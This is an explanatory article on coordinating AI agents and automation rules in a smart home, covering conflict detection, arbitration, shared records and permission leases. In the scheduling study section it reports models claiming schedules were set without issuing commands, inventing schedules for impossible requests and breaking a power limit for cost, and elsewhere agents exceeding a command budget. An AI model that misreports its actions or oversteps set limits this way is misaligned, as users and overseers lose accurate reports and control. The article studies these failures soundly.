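Suppose the vacuum in the flat needs 40 minutes to clean the study and must charge until 7:55. Its agent has the instruction "clean the study before the call" but doesn't know when the call is. If the call is at nine, the vacuum should start at 7:55 and finish at 8:35. If the call has moved to 8:30, the vacuum should stay in its dock, because noise during the call would do more harm than the dust. The agent has the same information in both cases and no action is right in both, so it can't guarantee a good result by reasoning about the instruction. If the battery were full at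 seven, the agent wouldn't need to know the time of the call, because the vacuum could start at once and finish at 7:40, before either call.

An agent that tosses a coin at 7:55 is right half the time whichever case is real, and no rule can guarantee a higher success rate. If k states look the same to the agent and have no correct action in common, the best rate it can guarantee is 1/k. Discussion between devices doesn't raise that rate if none of them has the information that tells the states apart. If the phone has the new time, one message from it solves the problem, and failing to send that message is a communication fault.

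Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol on 40 logs of changes to a shared setting. The model had to identify the version currently in force. When the last event in the log was hidden, three answers were equally likely:

| What the model received | Correct, last event visible | Correct, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 at each level | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
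| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the methods that left the fact hidden did significantly better than chance. Heng built the logs to make the answer impossible to infer, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that the model's reasoning wasn't the obstacle.

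A follow-up test with Claude Haiku 5.5 gives reason to doubt the independence assumption. In 76 of 80 tasks, the model answered as though the hidden event had changed nothing. If six device agents ran on that model and none had received notice that the call had moved, they would probably all keep the old time, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

The condition also helps decide what a handover must include. A message has enough detail if it never makes two situations look alike when they call for different actions. Finding the smallest such message is NP-hard, but Heng describes a simple way to find a sufficient one. The method starts with a short message and checks for two situations that need different actions but that the message doesn't distinguish. It adds the smallest detail that separates them, repeats this until no such pair remains, and then removes anything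 unnecessary. For the vacuum, this adds the call's time but not its title.

In a simulation of purchasing rules without language models, this method selected an average of 3.5 of about 12 available details when a sufficient set existed. The selection had to change whenever the rules did. Still using the old details and old rules, the system accepted 3,961 invalid purchases; with the old details and new rules, it blocked 2,618 valid ones. A household has the same problem when someone adds a rule about sleeping visitors but the messages to the vacuum still contain only the time of the call.

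### Correct parts that do not fit together

Devices can also fail when no fact is missing, because choices that are acceptable separately may be impossible together. Suppose the vacuum and the washing machine must each run for one of the two hours before nine, and the window must be open for one of those hours. The person wants the window open during vacuuming because of the dust, the vacuum and washing machine running in the same hour so that the other is quiet, and the window shut during the wash for the neighbours' sake. Any two of these rules can be satisfied together, but not all three. If each pair of devices checks only its own rule, every check passes even though no schedule satisfies them all.

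Heng draws on an older result from database theory, that such pairwise checks are always sufficient if the connections between the parties form a tree but may miss a contradiction if they form a loop. If an orchestrator holds all the shared details, the connections form a star instead of a loop. A star is a kind of tree, so pairwise checks are then sufficient.

He tested this problem on 40 tasks that involved matching terms across several vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no contradictions, but when separate agents each matched one pair, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a contradiction. Checking the whole network found all nine, though checking each pair had found none. The repair was clumsy, removing 47 links to resolve the nine contradictions and slightly lowering overall accuracy.

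The flat's circuit shows the same failure with a shared limit, since the heater and the washing machine each stay within it alone and exceed it together. Heng argues that a limit like this needs an *owner*, a program that can refuse an action that would break it or that gives each agent a fixed share. His test used a team of three agents that could run at most 20 commands between them, with five runs of each version:

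| Version | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Program that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed shares of 14 and 6 commands | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the total lowered the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but it rarely kept the team within the limit. Each agent could still judge that one more command was worthwhile, and nothing stopped it. The owner worked because the limit no longer depended on the agents' judgement. Progress on the task didn't fall in these runs. A single agent also stayed within the limit in all five of its runs, which fits the idea that divided responsibility was the problem.

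An owner protects only the quantity it measures. In an earlier trial of 27 runs, Heng's enforcing program made no difference because it counted something other than the commands the team was using up. A household program that allowed at most two appliances at a time would fail in the same way, because running just the heater and the washing machine together trips the circuit.

A team with a planner may still have nothing responsible for enforcing the limit. Heng's team had a planner and a verifier, and still exceeded the limit while the total was in view. An orchestrator that only mentions the 3.5-kilowatt limit in every sub-goal would leave the circuit just as exposed. To protect it, the orchestrator or a separate program has to approve each appliance's start or assign the two appliances separate hours. These tests were small, and the trials of the limit used one model, so they can't show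 how often households need such a program. A limit on combined power is an easy case, though, because every device gets the same meter reading.

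## When devices' sub-goals conflict

A program that approves each start can keep the flat's appliances within a power limit, but devices can also work against each other while staying within every limit. On a cold morning, the window motor's agent has the sub-goal of fresh air and the heater's agent has the sub-goal of warmth. Score an open window at 6 for fresh air and a running heater at 4 for warmth. Doing both at once wastes 8, because the heat goes straight outside:

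| Window | Heater | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Off | 0 |
| Shut | On | 4 |
| Open | Off | 6 |
| Open | On | 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 |

If the window motor's score covers only fresh air and the heater's covers only warmth, each device raises its own score by acting, whatever the other does. So the window opens and the heater runs, and the person gets 2 instead of the 6 they would have got from opening the window alone.

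Penalizing each device for the waste it adds would help, but the result would depend on which device acts first. If the window is already open, starting the heater would gain 4 and waste 8, so the heater stays off and the total is 6. If the heater is already running, opening the window would gain 6 and waste 8, so the window stays shut and the total is only 4.

The table assumes that both devices act at the same time, but they could take turns. If the motor airs the study first and the heater starts once the window is shut, the total is close to 6 + 4 = 10, minus a little for the warmth lost during airing. But neither sub-goal includes the other device, so a planner has to set the order or the two agents have to arrange it by exchanging messages.

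### How one rule interferes with another

Many smart homes already have this problem without any language models, because they run on simple rules that people install one at a time. *Interference* is when one device's action triggers, blocks or undoes another's. Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, classified the ways it happens. They divide each rule into a *trigger*, the event that starts it, a *condition* that must also hold, and an *action*, the command it sends. One rule's action can interfere with another rule's action, trigger or condition:

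| Kind of interference | Household example |
|---|---|
| Opposite commands to one device | When the television goes on, one rule opens the window if it is over 30 degrees and another closes it if it is raining |
| Opposite effects from two devices | One rule turns on the heater and another opens the window because the room is dark |
| An action triggers another rule | Someone turns on the television remotely before coming home, and this opens the window of an empty house |
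| An action leads to its own reversal | The air conditioner starts, total power use passes a threshold, and an energy-saving rule turns it off again |
| A loop | Lights turn on below 30 lux and off above 50 lux, so they flash on and off |
| An action makes another rule's condition true | A fan rule applies only while the heater is on, and another rule turns on the heater |
| An action makes another rule's condition false | A bedtime rule turns off a floor lamp, and a burglar alarm rule that checks the lamp stops working |

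Opposite commands don't reliably cancel out. When Chi and colleagues ran the two television rules on one window switch, the switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order.

Longer chains are harder to notice. Chi and colleagues found three published apps that could together unlock a door when a sensor detected motion, although no single app linked motion to the lock. The first turned on power outlets in response to motion, the second changed the home's mode when a switch turned on, and the third restored the lock settings saved for that mode.

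Some interference is useful, such as a heater rule meant to start a fan. Chi and colleagues therefore let the resident decide what to do about each interaction they detect, although they call all of them threats. When a resident installs an app, their program, HomeGuard, describes the interaction, and the resident can keep the app, remove it or change its settings.

### Effects that travel through the room

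A heater and a window motor interfere through temperature, even if neither sends the other a message. Temperature is a *physical channel*, a property of the room through which devices affect one another, as are noise, light and motion. A program that only compares the device names in two rules can't detect these effects.

Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured the physical effects of devices in a real house with 14 controllable devices, six sensors and 39 apps. They turned on the devices one at a time and recorded the sensor readings for 30 minutes. They then fitted the results to equations for how heat, sound and other effects spread, and searched for combinations of apps that broke a set of safety rules. The search found 16 violations, and the researchers reproduced all 16 in the house.

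Five came from a robot vacuum. It started cleaning when the residents left, and the motion sensor detected it. That set off several rules meant for people, including one that unlocked a door.

Other violations needed several devices at once. The air conditioner, washing machine and dryer together were loud enough to set off a sound sensor, which could turn on the lights and the television and call the resident. Sound levels combine as

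L = 10 log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + … + 10^(Lₙ/10)).

By this formula, two appliances at 60 decibels produce 63 together, and three produce about 64.8. If a sensor reacts at 64, running all three sets it off, though running any two doesn't. A program that checks appliances only in pairs would miss this conflict.

Measurement also prevents false alarms. Ozmen and colleagues estimated that an earlier method, which inferred physical effects from the wording of app descriptions, would have found 2 of the 16 violations and raised 18 false alarms. For example, it linked the oven to the temperature sensor, although the oven alone didn't warm the sensor enough to trigger a rule.

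The study covers only one house, and confirming the 16 violations doesn't show how many others the search missed. The results also depend on where the devices are. After the researchers moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical effects behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. Moving a portable heater closer to a thermometer could also change the results, so a household would need to repeat the check when it rearranges a room.

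### Finding conflicts before they happen

HomeGuard checks an app before it runs. It follows every path through the app's code and writes out the trigger, condition and action of each rule. It then looks for pairs of rules that send opposite commands to one device or push temperature, light, humidity or noise in opposite directions. To find the second kind of pair, it uses a table that shows whether each command increases, decreases or has no effect on each of these properties.

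Two opposing rules are harmless if they can never apply at the same time. HomeGuard checks for this by giving all their requirements to a *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying every requirement at once. The television rules require "over 30 degrees" and "raining", which can both be true, for example when it is 31 degrees and raining, so the conflict is real. If one rule requires less than 200 lux and another more than 800 lux from the same sensor, no value satisfies both, so the pair is harmless.

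That last check can't rule out a loop, because the lights in the table can loop without the light level ever being below 30 and above 50 lux at once. For loops and other trigger effects, HomeGuard checks whether one rule's action could cause the event that starts the other.

HomeGuard at first extracted the rules correctly from 124 of 146 apps. Chi and colleagues then added support for devices and functions it had failed to recognise. They tested every pair of 90 apps that control devices, and checking a pair took at most 1.2 seconds on a phone. To cover many possible homes, they treated all devices of the same type as one device, so the test would find more conflicts than would occur in a home where two apps control different lamps.

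The table of effects is also crude. An open window cools a room in January but may warm it during a heatwave, and a single entry can't describe both. Timing is another weakness. Yu and Liu (2021), in *TAPInspector*, give an example with three rules:

- Below 10 degrees, turn on the heater.
- Above 20 degrees, open the window.
- Above 26 degrees, turn off the heater.

As the room warms, it reaches 20 degrees first and the window opens. If it is cold outside, the room may never reach 26, so the heater keeps running with the window open. A checker that ignores how slowly a room warms may miss this, treating the second and third rules as if they applied at the same moment and concluding that the heater turns off.

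TAPInspector runs a model checker, the kind of program that tested UFO³, and accounts for delays and slow changes. It checks *safety properties*, which forbid something bad, such as an unlocked door in an empty home, and *liveness properties*, which require something good to happen eventually, such as the heater turning off. The three rules above break a liveness property, even though each one works as written.

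Delays can also reverse the order of commands. In one of Yu and Liu's examples, one rule turns on a curling iron ten minutes after someone arrives, and another turns it off when they leave. If the person stays for only five minutes, the iron turns on in an empty home. Platforms add their own delays. According to Yu and Liu, the delay on one service is usually one or two minutes but can reach 15.

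Yu and Liu identified nine new types of interference and reproduced them on two commercial platforms. TAPInspector found 533 violations in 1,108 published apps. Published apps can therefore conflict, but this count doesn't measure how many homes have installed conflicting combinations.

### Turning a conflict into a repair

After a conflict is detected, someone still has to change the rules. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) automated this step by using a model checker to test the negation of the property it would normally check.

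The household might require the heater to be off when nobody is home. In one of their examples, an open window can break this requirement by cooling the room until a rule turns on the heater, or by preventing the room from reaching the temperature at which another rule turns it off. TAPFixer derives a repair in four steps:

1. The checker finds a sequence of events that leaves the heater running in an empty home.
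2. TAPFixer loosens its model of the home to allow behaviour that the existing rules don't produce, since those rules may contain no solution.
3. It gives the checker the opposite requirement, that the heater must be on when nobody is home. Any sequence that breaks this has the heater off in an empty home, which is what the household wanted.
4. It discards sequences that couldn't happen and turns what remains into changes to the rules.

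In this example, the changes remove the cause of the problem by turning off the heater when the person leaves and letting it start only when someone is home. Yu and colleagues contrast removing the cause with repairs that act only after a conflict has occurred, such as restarting a ventilation fan that another rule has interrupted.

TAPFixer repaired an average of 86.65% of the violations it found in a test on 1,177 rules from published apps and 53 requirements. The quality of a repair still depends on which requirements someone has written down. If the only requirement is that the heater never runs with the window open, a rule that keeps the window shut all winter satisfies it, so the household also needs a requirement for fresh air.

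### A map of the home for a language model

Language models can read rules written in ordinary language, but the rules don't state every physical effect. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, June 2026) adds that information with a *knowledge graph*, a map of the home's rooms, devices and rules with labelled links between them. One type of link records what a device affects, such as a running vacuum's effect on the motion sensor. Other links then lead from the sensor to the rule that unlocks the front door. The language model receives the part of the graph for one apartment and looks for conflicts.

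The researchers tested the system on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict and 115 were not. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the graph, and with and without seven worked examples in the prompt. *Precision* is the share of flagged rules that really conflict, and *recall* is the share of conflicting rules that the system flags:

| Claude Sonnet 4 received | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
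|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Rule text and seven examples | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Graph | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Graph and seven examples | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Without examples, the graph reduced wrong classifications from 60 to 38. Marghalani and colleagues conclude that the graph matters more than the model or the prompt. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the graph contained physical facts that the rule text lacked, and a plain list of those facts might have helped as much.

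The accuracy of 0.96 is probably too high for real homes. Four of the seven examples targeted the kinds of false alarm the system had raised on the same test set, and the researchers call the perfect precision optimistic. The apartments were also simple, averaging about three rules each, compared with 39 apps in the house that Ozmen and colleagues studied.

Without examples, the system found 89% of direct contradictions but only 52% of conflicts in which one rule sets off another by changing something like temperature. The heater and the window can conflict in this way. Missing links in the graph may explain part of this weakness, and the researchers suggest describing such effects more completely.

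SHACR also proposes repairs, such as adding a condition to a rule, but it can apply them only after the user approves. It isn't allowed to delete rules or devices. After a repair, it checks whether the two rules still send contradictory commands to the same device. That check suits direct contradictions, but it can't confirm that a vacuum will no longer unlock the door. The reported tests measured how well SHACR detects conflicts, not how well its repairs work.

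### Ways of settling a conflict

Some conflicts appear only while the devices are in use, when one device receives two valid but incompatible commands or two devices need the room in different states. Deciding which of two incompatible commands takes effect is called *arbitration*. There are five simple, common-sense methods, and each can fail in the flat.

With **fixed priority**, the designer ranks the devices or goals in advance. This suits emergencies, such as when a smoke alarm unlocks a door that a routine rule has locked. It works badly when a small gain in one goal outranks a large loss in another. If fresh air always comes before warmth, the window may reopen at 8:55 because carbon dioxide has just passed its threshold, leaving the person to take the call in a cold room.

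One way to resolve conflicts is to follow the latest command, which lets a person correct an earlier instruction by giving a new one. But commands can arrive out of order. If a phone sends "open the window" at 7:58 and a slow service delivers it at 8:03, it overrides the "close" command issued at 8:01. Ordering commands by when they were issued would prevent this error, but a recent routine command could still override an important earlier one.

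A **weighted sum** lets a program take account of how much each goal gains or loses. The program gives each goal a weight and chooses the plan with the highest weighted total. Suppose fresh air and warmth have equal weight, and one plan scores 10 for air and 2 for warmth while another scores 6 and 5. The program chooses the first plan, by 12 to 11, even if the person can't work in a room that scores below 4 for warmth. Minimum requirements and safety limits therefore have to stay outside the sum, so that a high score for one goal can't make up for breaking them.

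Airing the room first and heating it afterwards meets both goals, but only if there is enough time. With a call at nine, there is time for an hour of airing and 45 minutes of heating. If the call moves to 8:30, heating has to start by 7:45. The motor takes a minute to close the window, so airing must stop by 7:44. A fixed sequence that airs for the full hour leaves the room cold for the call. The planner has to shorten the airing or leave the room cooler.

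Asking the person can settle a conflict that depends on preference, such as whether they prefer a cool, fresh room or a warm, stuffy one. It fails if the answer comes too late, for example because the person is in the shower and doesn't reply until after a call has begun. The program therefore needs a time limit for the answer and a safe default. HomeGuard asks when someone installs an app, which avoids interruptions later, but an interaction the person accepts then may become dangerous when they install another app months later. To catch such chains, HomeGuard stores accepted interactions and includes them in later checks.

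These methods can be combined. In the flat, a program could first rule out any plan that breaks the power limit or leaves the room below a minimum temperature. It could then look for an order that serves both goals and use the weighted sum to choose among the possible schedules. If the best two score nearly the same, it could ask the resident, and use the default if they don't answer in time.

### Clashing deadlines, calendars and power limits

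In a July 2026 study, Jonah, Moses and colleagues tested whether language models keep to such limits when a cheaper schedule would break them. A single agent scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger, using electricity prices from Great Britain. The prices, weather data and requests were realistic, but the agent controlled no physical appliances.

On ordinary days, when the models sent commands through a structured format, four of the five scheduled every requested appliance, and the fifth succeeded in 97% of runs. Qwen 3 32B scheduled all three appliances in every run, compared with only one of five attempts in the earlier study by El Makroum and colleagues, whose system read its commands from free text. When the new agent also used free text, Qwen's success rate fell to 75%, so the format seems to explain part of the improvement.

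The researchers then created 13 situations with conflicting requirements. In the deadline tests, the cheapest charging period ended after the car had to be ready. In the power tests, the home had a 9-kilowatt limit, and running the 7.4-kilowatt charger alongside either of the other appliances would exceed it. The calendar tests included night shifts and several possible departure times, and some requests were impossible. In another test, the person asked for overnight charging but the calendar showed a departure at 5:30, and the correct response was to follow the calendar.

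Each cell gives the percentage of correct runs, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one stating that firm limits come before cost and that the agent must report impossible requests:

| Model | Deadline | Power limit | Calendar | Impossible request | Instruction against calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 100 / 83 | 33 / 100 |
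| Qwen 3 32B | 75 / 92 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 100 | 17 / 67 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 67 / 67 | 50 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 / 58 | 50 / 67 | 56 / 33 | 50 / 0 | 67 / 0 |

GPT-4o-mini had found the cheapest possible schedule in every ordinary run, but it broke the power limit every time. Its invalid schedules were cheaper than the best valid ones, so a test that compared only electricity costs would have ranked them first. The more explicit prompt helped some models but made Llama worse on several tests.

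The researchers ran each situation only three times with each prompt, so each percentage in the last column is based on three runs. Newer models may do better. The results still matter for choosing a household planner, because good performance on easy schedules did not predict whether a model would respect a limit.

Whether the calendar should always overrule the person is also debatable. Someone who asks for overnight charging may have cancelled the early trip and forgotten to delete it from the calendar. A short question would settle this, but the agent had no tool for asking one.

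The failures on the calendar tests show why a program should check the schedule itself and not just the model's explanation. In one case with no time to spare, Claude and Gemini correctly stated that the car had to be ready by 6:30, then started charging half an hour too late. Qwen and Llama sometimes invented a schedule for impossible requests, Qwen in 7 runs and Llama in 6. In 89% of its failed attempts to schedule one appliance using free-text commands, Claude told the user that the schedule was set without having issued any command.

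Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend a separate program that checks every schedule against fixed rules before any device acts. It would check running times, deadlines, the calendar and the power limit, and look for missing or duplicate appliances. Such a program could protect the flat's circuit too, but someone would first have to enter the 3.5-kilowatt limit and the minimum temperature for the study.

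### Devices that answer to someone else

Parties other than the person and the software acting for them can also control a household device. Chi and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers on the SmartThings platform could update an app for all its users without their knowledge. An app that passed HomeGuard's check at installation could then behave differently, so the platform would need to repeat the check after each update.

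Electricity companies can have more direct control. In a *demand-response* programme, the company pays customers to let it reduce their electricity use when the grid is under strain. On a hot day in August 2022, Xcel Energy in Colorado locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers who had joined such a programme, and for several hours they couldn't make their homes cooler, the local television station Denver7 reported. The company pointed out that the programme was voluntary and said this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override the setting.

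The customers had agreed to give up some control, and reducing demand can help prevent a power cut that would affect everyone. But the company's command still conflicted with what some of them wanted that afternoon. None of the five methods above would have let a household program change the result, because the company's command had fixed priority.

A household program can plan around such a command if it receives notice early enough. Suppose the company will limit the flat's heater to 17 degrees from eight to nine, and the heater's agent reports this to the orchestrator at seven. The orchestrator can air the study for 13 minutes, close the window and heat from 7:15 to 8:00. The room will be less fresh and will cool a little before the call. If the heater's agent accepts the sub-goal of 20 degrees without reporting the restriction, the orchestrator will start heating at about eight, when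 the heater can no longer reach that temperature.

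## Keeping shared records and granting permission to act

An orchestrator can plan around a limit on the heater only if it has an up-to-date record of that limit. The devices' *shared state* is the common record of their actions and current condition. Without it, each device relies on its own record, and those records stop matching. A message about a call that has moved to 8:30 may not reach the heater until 8:20. A device that restarts after a power cut has only the information it last saved. Two controllers may also command the same desk lamp. If the speaker turns it on at 8:50 for the video call and an energy-saving routine on the phone turns it off at 8:52, the speaker's record still shows the lamp as on.

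A reliable check on a command has to happen when the device is about to act. Checking when someone schedules the command isn't enough because, as Seo and colleagues point out, device states can change unpredictably before it runs.

### An old command and a cold room

Suppose the window motor's agent keeps a list of pending jobs and copies it to permanent storage only occasionally, to reduce wear on its memory chip. It makes one copy at 7:01, just after receiving the command to open the window.

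| Time | Event | Window | Orchestrator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:01 | The orchestrator sends "open to ten centimetres", and the window's agent saves its list and opens the window | Open | Open |
| 8:01 | The orchestrator sends "close", and the motor closes the window | Shut | Shut |
| 8:02 | The heater starts | Shut | Shut |
| 8:10 | The window's agent restarts after an update and loads the list from 7:01 | Shut | Shut |
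| 8:11 | The agent finds "open" on the list and opens the window | Open | Shut |
| 8:12 | The agent reports the job as done, and the orchestrator discards the report as a duplicate | Open | Shut |
| 8:47 | The heater finishes and the orchestrator announces that the room is ready | Open | Shut |

The "open" command at 8:11 is a *stale command*, one that was right when the orchestrator sent it but no longer fits the situation. Two sensible precautions against lost messages made the failure worse. UFO³ would class "open to ten centimetres" as safe to resend, but it is safe only while the window is still supposed to be open. Discarding duplicate reports is also normally harmless, but here the second report was the only sign that the window had moved.

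An expiry time or a version number on the command would have prevented this. Suppose the shared record was at version 12 when the orchestrator sent "open" and at version 15 after the window closed. A program that compares the two numbers before the motor moves can refuse the old command. This program has to run between the agent and the motor, because the command at 8:11 came from the device's own storage, not the network.

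### What the protocols settle

Household devices and agents already exchange messages under published standards, which help commands arrive in a form the device can use. But two valid commands can still reflect incompatible ideas of what the person wants, a problem called a *conflict of intent*. Of four prominent standards, only Matter addresses such conflicts directly, and only for thermostats.

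**MQTT** carries short messages between devices. A device *publishes* a message on a topic, such as "study/window", and a central server forwards it to every device *subscribed* to that topic. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019) defines three delivery levels: at most once, at least once and exactly once. Exactly-once delivery would not have prevented the failure in the flat, because the window's agent received the command once and carried it out twice.

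The server can also deliver an old command itself. In OASIS's *Contradictory statements on Message Expiry and Retained messages* (2020), a mailing-list discussion, Roger Light explains that messages can queue for a device that has subscribed and then disconnected. The sender can give a message a lifetime in seconds, after which the server deletes any copy it hasn't started to deliver. A message without a lifetime doesn't expire. A ten-minute lifetime would remove an "open" command that had waited on the server since 7:01, but not one saved on the device.

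An MQTT server can keep one *retained* message per topic for devices that subscribe later, and each new retained message replaces the last. If the phone publishes a call time of 8:30 and a laptop with an outdated calendar then publishes 9:00, the server keeps 9:00. MQTT does not interpret message contents, so the programs using it must determine which time is right.

Matter defines the commands, so a lamp can respond to "off" from controllers of different makes. Devices join a secure network called a *fabric*. The Matter Handbook defines an administrator as a device or app that manages security and privileges on a fabric. One device can belong to several fabrics at once, which the Connectivity Standards Alliance, Matter's developer, promotes as a way for people to use several platforms without choosing a single controller. Belonging to several fabrics also means the desk lamp accepts both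 the speaker's "on" and the phone's "off".

Later versions of Matter make devices more predictable. Some robot vacuums used to require a controller to cancel the current job before starting another, while others didn't. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2* describes a common standard for these command sequences. Compliant vacuums should now behave the same way, but the standard doesn't determine whether the person would want the second job to replace the first.

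Matter 1.6 added *Joint Fabric*, which lets controllers from several platforms manage one network through a central datastore. Montenegro, Son and colleagues present it in *CSA Matter 1.6 Release* as a way to share control "without stepping on each other's toes". All the controllers can then find the same devices, and the person has to set up each one only once. But two controllers that both list a lamp can still send it conflicting on and off commands.

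The same release addresses conflicting intent more directly with a new feature, Thermostat Suggestions. According to Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, thermostats may currently carry out any instruction they receive, regardless of the person's recent choices. The feature lets a controller instead suggest one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the person's preferences and current conditions, and gives a standard explanation if it doesn't follow the suggestion.

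Suppose the person turns up the heating by hand at 8:10, and an energy-saving routine suggests a cooler preset at 8:12. The thermostat can treat the manual change as evidence of what the person wants and ignore the suggestion. It can also stop an automation on another platform from overriding a commitment to a demand-response programme.

This works for some conflicts, but the thermostat still has to infer what the person wants. If the person changes their mind at 8:12 and asks the speaker for a cooler room, the thermostat might ignore that request too if the speaker's platform sends it as a suggestion. The feature also doesn't cover the window motor. Device makers will adopt the new features on their own schedules, so many homes may not have them for some time.

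**The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** gives language models a standard way to use tools. In the flat, a program connected to the window motor could offer an "open window" tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled". In July 2026, the protocol's developers removed its built-in sessions, so any copy of a server can now handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application that needs to carry information between calls can create an identifier for it, which the model passes back later. The application must therefore keep its own record of whether the window is open.

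The July version also gives tools a new way to ask the person a question before acting. The server returns the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The window's tool could ask "The heater is on. Open anyway?" only if its developer had programmed it to check the heater.

Tools can also include hints about their effects. An application might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but require confirmation for a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A fixed hint is inadequate for a tool that opens a window, because opening it is harmless at 7:00 but spoils the result at 8:11.

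**Agent2Agent (A2A)** covers messages between agents that may come from different companies. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its aims letting agents discover one another's capabilities and work on tasks together without access to one another's internal state, so each agent's tools, memory and plans stay hidden from the others. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four things: a card describing each agent, a task with an identifier and a status, a message, and an *artifact*, which is the output of the task.

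The heater's agent could use A2A to ask the window's agent to close the window, then track the task until it was marked complete. But it couldn't see the old "open" command in the window agent's list. Hiding internal details makes it easier for companies to connect their products, but agents then have to send each other relevant facts without being asked.

### How HearthNet keeps its record

HearthNet, the prototype that Zhan and colleagues built on the rule that devices are not agents, sends its messages over MQTT and adds its own checks for stale commands. Its software has several roles:

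- The **root agent** runs on a small desktop computer and receives the person's requests through a chat app. It divides requests, settles conflicts and is the only agent that can grant permission to act.
- Two **managers** translate their parts of the request into device actions. One runs on a mini-PC and controls lights, speakers and similar devices, and the other runs on an Android phone and operates appliances through their makers' apps.
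- The **librarian** copies the agents' messages into the shared record. It can't issue commands and has no device passwords.
- **Adapters** are simple programs that pass approved commands to the devices.

The librarian stores the record in Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to files. Each saved change, or *commit*, has a unique identifier, and older versions remain available. When an agent sends a message, it can include the identifier of the version it worked from, so others can check whether that version is still current.

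Each request goes through four stages:

1. **Ground.** The agent that receives a message loads the current device states, the household's policy and the latest version identifier.
2. **Propose.** The root agent divides the request, and the managers propose specific actions. No device moves yet.
3. **Verify and grant.** The root agent checks whether each action fits the latest record, the person's current intent and the policy. If so, it issues an *actuation lease*, a short-lived permission to act.
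4. **Execute and record.** The manager uses the lease to send the command through the adapter and reports the outcome. The librarian records the proposal, the decision and the result.

Every message starts with the current record, so a restarted agent recovers the information it needs. Zhan and colleagues write that it behaves identically to an agent that never stopped, but this is too strong, since a language model can respond differently to the same input.

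A lease has seven fields. In the flat, they would guard against these errors:

| Field | Error |
|---|---|
| Which manager may use it | The phone's manager uses a permission meant for the window's manager |
| Device or type of device | A permission for the study window opens the bedroom window |
| Operation and its limits | The window opens fully instead of ten centimetres |
| Version of the shared record | The window opens although the heater has started since the approval |
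| Version of the policy | The window opens under an old rule, after the person has banned open windows at night |
| Expiry time | A delayed command opens the window an hour late |
| Reason for the decision | The person can't find out afterwards why the window opened |

The reason helps people trace mistakes but doesn't block any command. The expiry time and the record's version each catch errors that the other misses. If the root agent issues a ten-minute lease at 8:00 and the call moves at 8:02, the lease hasn't expired but the record has changed. If it starts to rain and no sensor detects it, the record stays the same, and only the expiry time limits how long the permission lasts.

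Comparing versions is difficult because the librarian adds a commit for each event it records. If a lamp in the living room turns on just after the root agent approves the window command, the lease refers to an old version even though nothing relevant has changed. A strict comparison would reject the command unnecessarily. In the demonstration, the root agent determined that the *relevant* state had advanced. A separate version number for each group of devices might avoid relying on the model's judgement, but the window and the heater would have to share one because both affect the room's temperature.

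The permission system could also leave a device in a bad state. Every action that changes a device needs a fresh lease, even closing a window. The root agent relies on a language model hosted by an outside company, so an internet failure at eight could prevent it from issuing the lease to close the window. A household version would need a few permanent permissions for actions that make the home safer.

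### What five trials can establish

Zhan and colleagues tested three scenes on real devices. In the first, the work-from-home routine, one of the five runs failed because the phone's manager picked the wrong app icon. The researchers found the cause with the help of the record. In the second, HearthNet detected and resolved a conflict over the lights in all five runs.

The third scene resembled the failure with the window. The researchers restarted a manager, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart, using its old lease and an outdated version of the record. HearthNet rejected the command in all five trials. It also rejected expired or invalid leases in five out of five trials and never rejected a valid command. The librarian recorded all 153 events. Checking leases added almost no delay. Each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in 95% of cases, while each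 use of the language model typically took one to five seconds.

Five successes in five trials are weak evidence of a high success rate. A system that works with probability p passes five independent trials with probability p⁵. A system that works 87% of the time would pass all five about half the time, and one that works 55% of the time would still pass all five about 5% of the time.

A few trials can test the simplest checks reasonably well. For example, a program that compares an expiry time with the clock always gives the same result for the same input. Resolving conflicts, however, depends on a language model's judgement, and five runs of one staged conflict are weak evidence of how it would handle others. Zhan and colleagues have tested only one small installation.

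They also assumed that agents might crash but would otherwise be honest. They excluded compromised agents and *replay attacks*, in which an attacker resends an old command. If the window's manager falsely reported that the window was shut, the room could stay cold even if every field in the heater's lease were valid.

### What the person said and what the system inferred

The conflict over the lights shows that a valid record can still misrepresent the person. In the first scene, the person wrote only "I'm working from home today", and the system set the lights to a "club-style tone" below 60% brightness.

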